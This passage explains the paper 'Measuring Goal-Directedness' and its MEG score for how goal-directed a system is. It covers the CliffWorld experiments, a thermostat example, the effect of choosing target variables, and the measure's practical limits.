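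Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same ambiguity between a goal and its reverse. The paper defends the result by arguing that consistently bad performance is no more likely to be an accident than consistently good performance. It also offers a version that gives a negative score for doing worse than chance. That version assumes that systems try to succeed, which is a small normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

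### Unknown goals

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score over a class of candidates. The class can be all functions of chosen target variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Excluding the system's own actions from these variables rules out the wrapper. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

There is also a theorem about intermediate goals. Suppose decisions influence a distant target only through some intermediate variables, so that once these are known, the target carries no further information about the decisions. Then the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the target. An agent that pursues a result next week must therefore also look goal-directed with respect to the complete state of the world tomorrow. An observer can detect this goal-directedness without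 waiting for the result, but a high score doesn't show which result the agent ultimately wants.

The paper's experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal is worth 10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1. The researchers measured MEG for the true reward function and for the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could find. As they made an optimal policy more random, both scores fell towards zero.

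In the other experiment, the policies were always optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell as the task became easier, because success then gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit, as with a larger target in Yudkowsky's measure. The score with an unknown utility function stayed high, because the policy headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those were its only goals. The utility function that best predicted its behavior was therefore narrower than the one for which it was optimal. Even in this small world, the measure was more reliable for detecting that the policy had a goal than for identifying the goal.

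MEG's comparison with random choice is also less demanding than the comparison in Orseau and colleagues' method. The mouse example can be restated with a thermostat, where whether the room is cold replaces the position of the cheese, and a comfortable temperature replaces getting the cheese. A thermostat that always responds correctly gets the full score of 1 bit per decision. MEG doesn't measure whether the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" would predict the thermostat equally well. It can distinguish a system that reliably brings about some result from one that acts at random, but a simple mechanism can also pass this test.

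### Which variables to measure

The score depends heavily on the target variables. A mouse that goes left regardless of where the cheese is scores zero if the target is only whether it gets the cheese. If the target also includes the cheese's position, the score rises to 1 bit, because the utility function "get the cheese when it is on the left and miss it when it is on the right" predicts every move. Leaving the mouse's action out of the target doesn't prevent this, because the position and the result together reveal which way the mouse went. But an observer can't always leave what a system sees out of the target. MacDermott and colleagues point out that for an agent that follows instructions, the target has to include the instruction.

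"Measuring Goal-Directedness" acknowledges that, with a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) when it is measured with respect to its own actions. Measuring how far a language model pursues the text it produces would therefore reveal little. A system may also score low because nobody thought to include the variable it pursues. The paper therefore interprets MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and a low score doesn't show that a system has no goal.

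To compute the score, an observer must run other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behavior isn't enough. In large environments the computation may be infeasible, and a search over neural-network utility functions may miss the best one and so give only a lower bound on the score. The score also reflects only the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may then encounter different situations and receive very different scores.

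MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding a network's internal algorithm could help with choosing variables and with unfamiliar situations, though they considered such methods immature in 2024. They planned to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, so that it would draw on more than behavior. The observer would still have to choose the variables carefully, because hidden states that record the network's own actions would make the wrapper possible again.
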